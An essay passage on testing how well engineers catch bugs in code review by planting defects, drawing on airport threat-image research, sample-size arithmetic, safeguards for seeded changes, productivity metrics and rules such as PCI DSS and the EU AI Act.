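Airport security officers' scores on planted threat images predict how well they detect real prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An officer whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

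But officers found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Other research at an international airport found that about a third of planted images looked unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, possibly because officers got better or came to recognise the images. A software firm would therefore need to keep replacing its seeded defects and avoid errors that look artificial. It could adapt bugs that earlier reviews missed.

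*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) used a procedure that a firm could copy, although it tested coding agents instead of people. The study used copies of ten open-source projects and 30 small, plausible pull requests, 25 with planted defects and five without. Some defects were visible in the code, such as calls to a function's old name after it had been renamed. Others broke a rule specific to the project. For each defect, the study set the scoring rule before opening the pull request and checked that it detected the defect in the changed code but not in the original.

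A test with planted defects also needs correct changes, because a reviewer who objected to everything would find every defect. The firm should count false alarms as well as defects found, and it should hide any AI reviewers' comments when it wants to measure what people can find alone. To measure what people add to an AI reviewer, it could choose defects that the AI had missed.

Testing people under different conditions would help to separate the reasons for missing a fault.

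| Conditions of the test | What a low score could mean |
|---|---|
| Normal workload, with no sign of which change contains a defect | Lack of time, attention, knowledge of the system or skill |
| Plenty of time, on the team's own code | Comprehension debt or lack of general skill |
| Plenty of time, on unfamiliar code with the necessary context supplied | Lack of general skill |

A team that found 70% of defects when it had plenty of time but only 30% in normal work would probably gain more from a lighter workload than from training. If it did well on unfamiliar code but poorly on its own code, its engineers should spend time studying their system. These comparisons are valid only if the defects in each test are about equally hard to find.

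### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a team reviews 40 changes, each with one seeded defect, and finds 28 of the defects. Its detection rate is 70%, but it could have done better or worse with a different 40 changes. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 55% to 82%.

If the same team scored 60% a year later, the fall could easily be due to chance. The usual way to plan such a comparison is to ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The approximate number of trials needed in each period is

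n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true detection rates in the two periods, and 7.84 comes from the chosen levels of certainty. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 trials in each period. At 45 minutes per trial, each member of a ten-person team would spend about 26 hours on trials in each period. A company with 500 reviewers could get the same number of trials by asking most of them to do one each.

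Larger losses are easier to detect. Detecting the fall from 60% to 45% in the earlier two-team example would take about 170 trials in each period, and detecting a fall from 70% to 50% would take about 90. A small team could therefore notice a severe decline but would probably miss a gradual one. Several small firms could pool their results if they used the same defects.

The formula treats every trial as independent. If one person reviews 35 changes, or many people review the same few changes, the results will be correlated and the firm will need more trials. The firm also can't reuse the first year's defects with reviewers who remember them. It could instead prepare two sets of defects, give each half of the reviewers a different set first, and then swap the sets, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in skill.

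A team that doesn't want to plant errors could have two people review the same changes separately. If the first finds 12 real defects, the second finds 10, and six are the same, the first person found six of the second's 10. This suggests that she finds about 60% of defects and that the changes contained about 20. The estimate will be too optimistic if both people notice the same obvious faults and miss the same obscure ones. The method also needs about as many defects as planting errors does.

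### Keeping the tests safe and fair

Someone could release a planted error by mistake, so it is safest to run tests on a separate copy of the code that cannot be released to customers. This also keeps planted errors away from coding agents, which could copy them into other work or fix them before anyone reviews the change.

Testing reviewers during normal work is riskier because the seeded change has to look like any other. The firm could keep a list of seeded changes that reviewers cannot see and have its release system block every change on it, even after approval. Once the review is finished, the system would reveal the error and close the change, and one named engineer should confirm that the change is gone. Even with these precautions, a firm would be wise not to seed defects in urgent repairs or in code that protects customers' safety.

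Airport data also show why a firm should not judge individuals by a few tests. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images each officer had to see before scores reliably separated stronger officers from weaker ones. A reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups, required 93 to 189 images in six months. A reliability of 0.8, which they consider the minimum when a result has consequences for an individual, required 159 to 324.

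Code reviewers could not come close to this in normal work. The airport added threats to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, an engineer who reviewed 44 changes a month would see only one or two seeded defects a month and would need more than six years to reach 100. The firm should therefore report results for large groups and let each reviewer see her own results privately. It should tell engineers about the programme in advance and leave individual scores out of pay and promotion decisions. Otherwise, reviewers may look for seeded defects instead of real ones, or warn each other when they find one.

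### What mandates would have to measure

These practices conflict with several measures firms use to enforce AI mandates. A firm that counts merged pull requests per engineer penalises anyone who spends an afternoon reading a colleague's change. It could instead treat review as part of each engineer's work and raise the output target only if the team has the hours to review the extra changes. Counting reviews, as Amazon has done, would only reward hurried reading.

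A firm that rewards engineers for the amount of code they generate with AI may be rewarding work they threw away, sometimes for good reason. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a finding that only 44% of agent-written code made it into the saved version of the project. Token quotas would have to exempt the time engineers spend on seeded-defect tests and on practising without AI.

More useful figures would show, for each level of risk, how many changes a person read, how many serious defects a second reading found, and how many seeded defects reviewers caught. These would take longer to collect than a token count, and the results could be embarrassing. Managers who want accurate figures would have to avoid turning them into individual targets.

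### Rules that already require a competent reviewer

Some formal rules already limit how far a firm can automate review or who may carry it out. RADAR does not clear code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on the accuracy of company accounts, so people at Meta still review that code. But Adams and colleagues do not mention any test of whether those reviewers are competent.

PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments, is more specific. Version 4.0 requires a manual or automated review of custom software before release. In a manual review, the reviewer must know code-review techniques and secure coding, and must not be the code's author. The online shop might therefore have to show that its reviewers are qualified, unless it used automated review.

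The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Coding agents do not normally count as high-risk under the Act, so this requirement would rarely cover engineers who review their work. Neither the card standard nor the AI Act sets a minimum share of defects that a reviewer must be able to find. EU aviation rules come closer to this by requiring more training for baggage screeners who score below a threshold on planted images.
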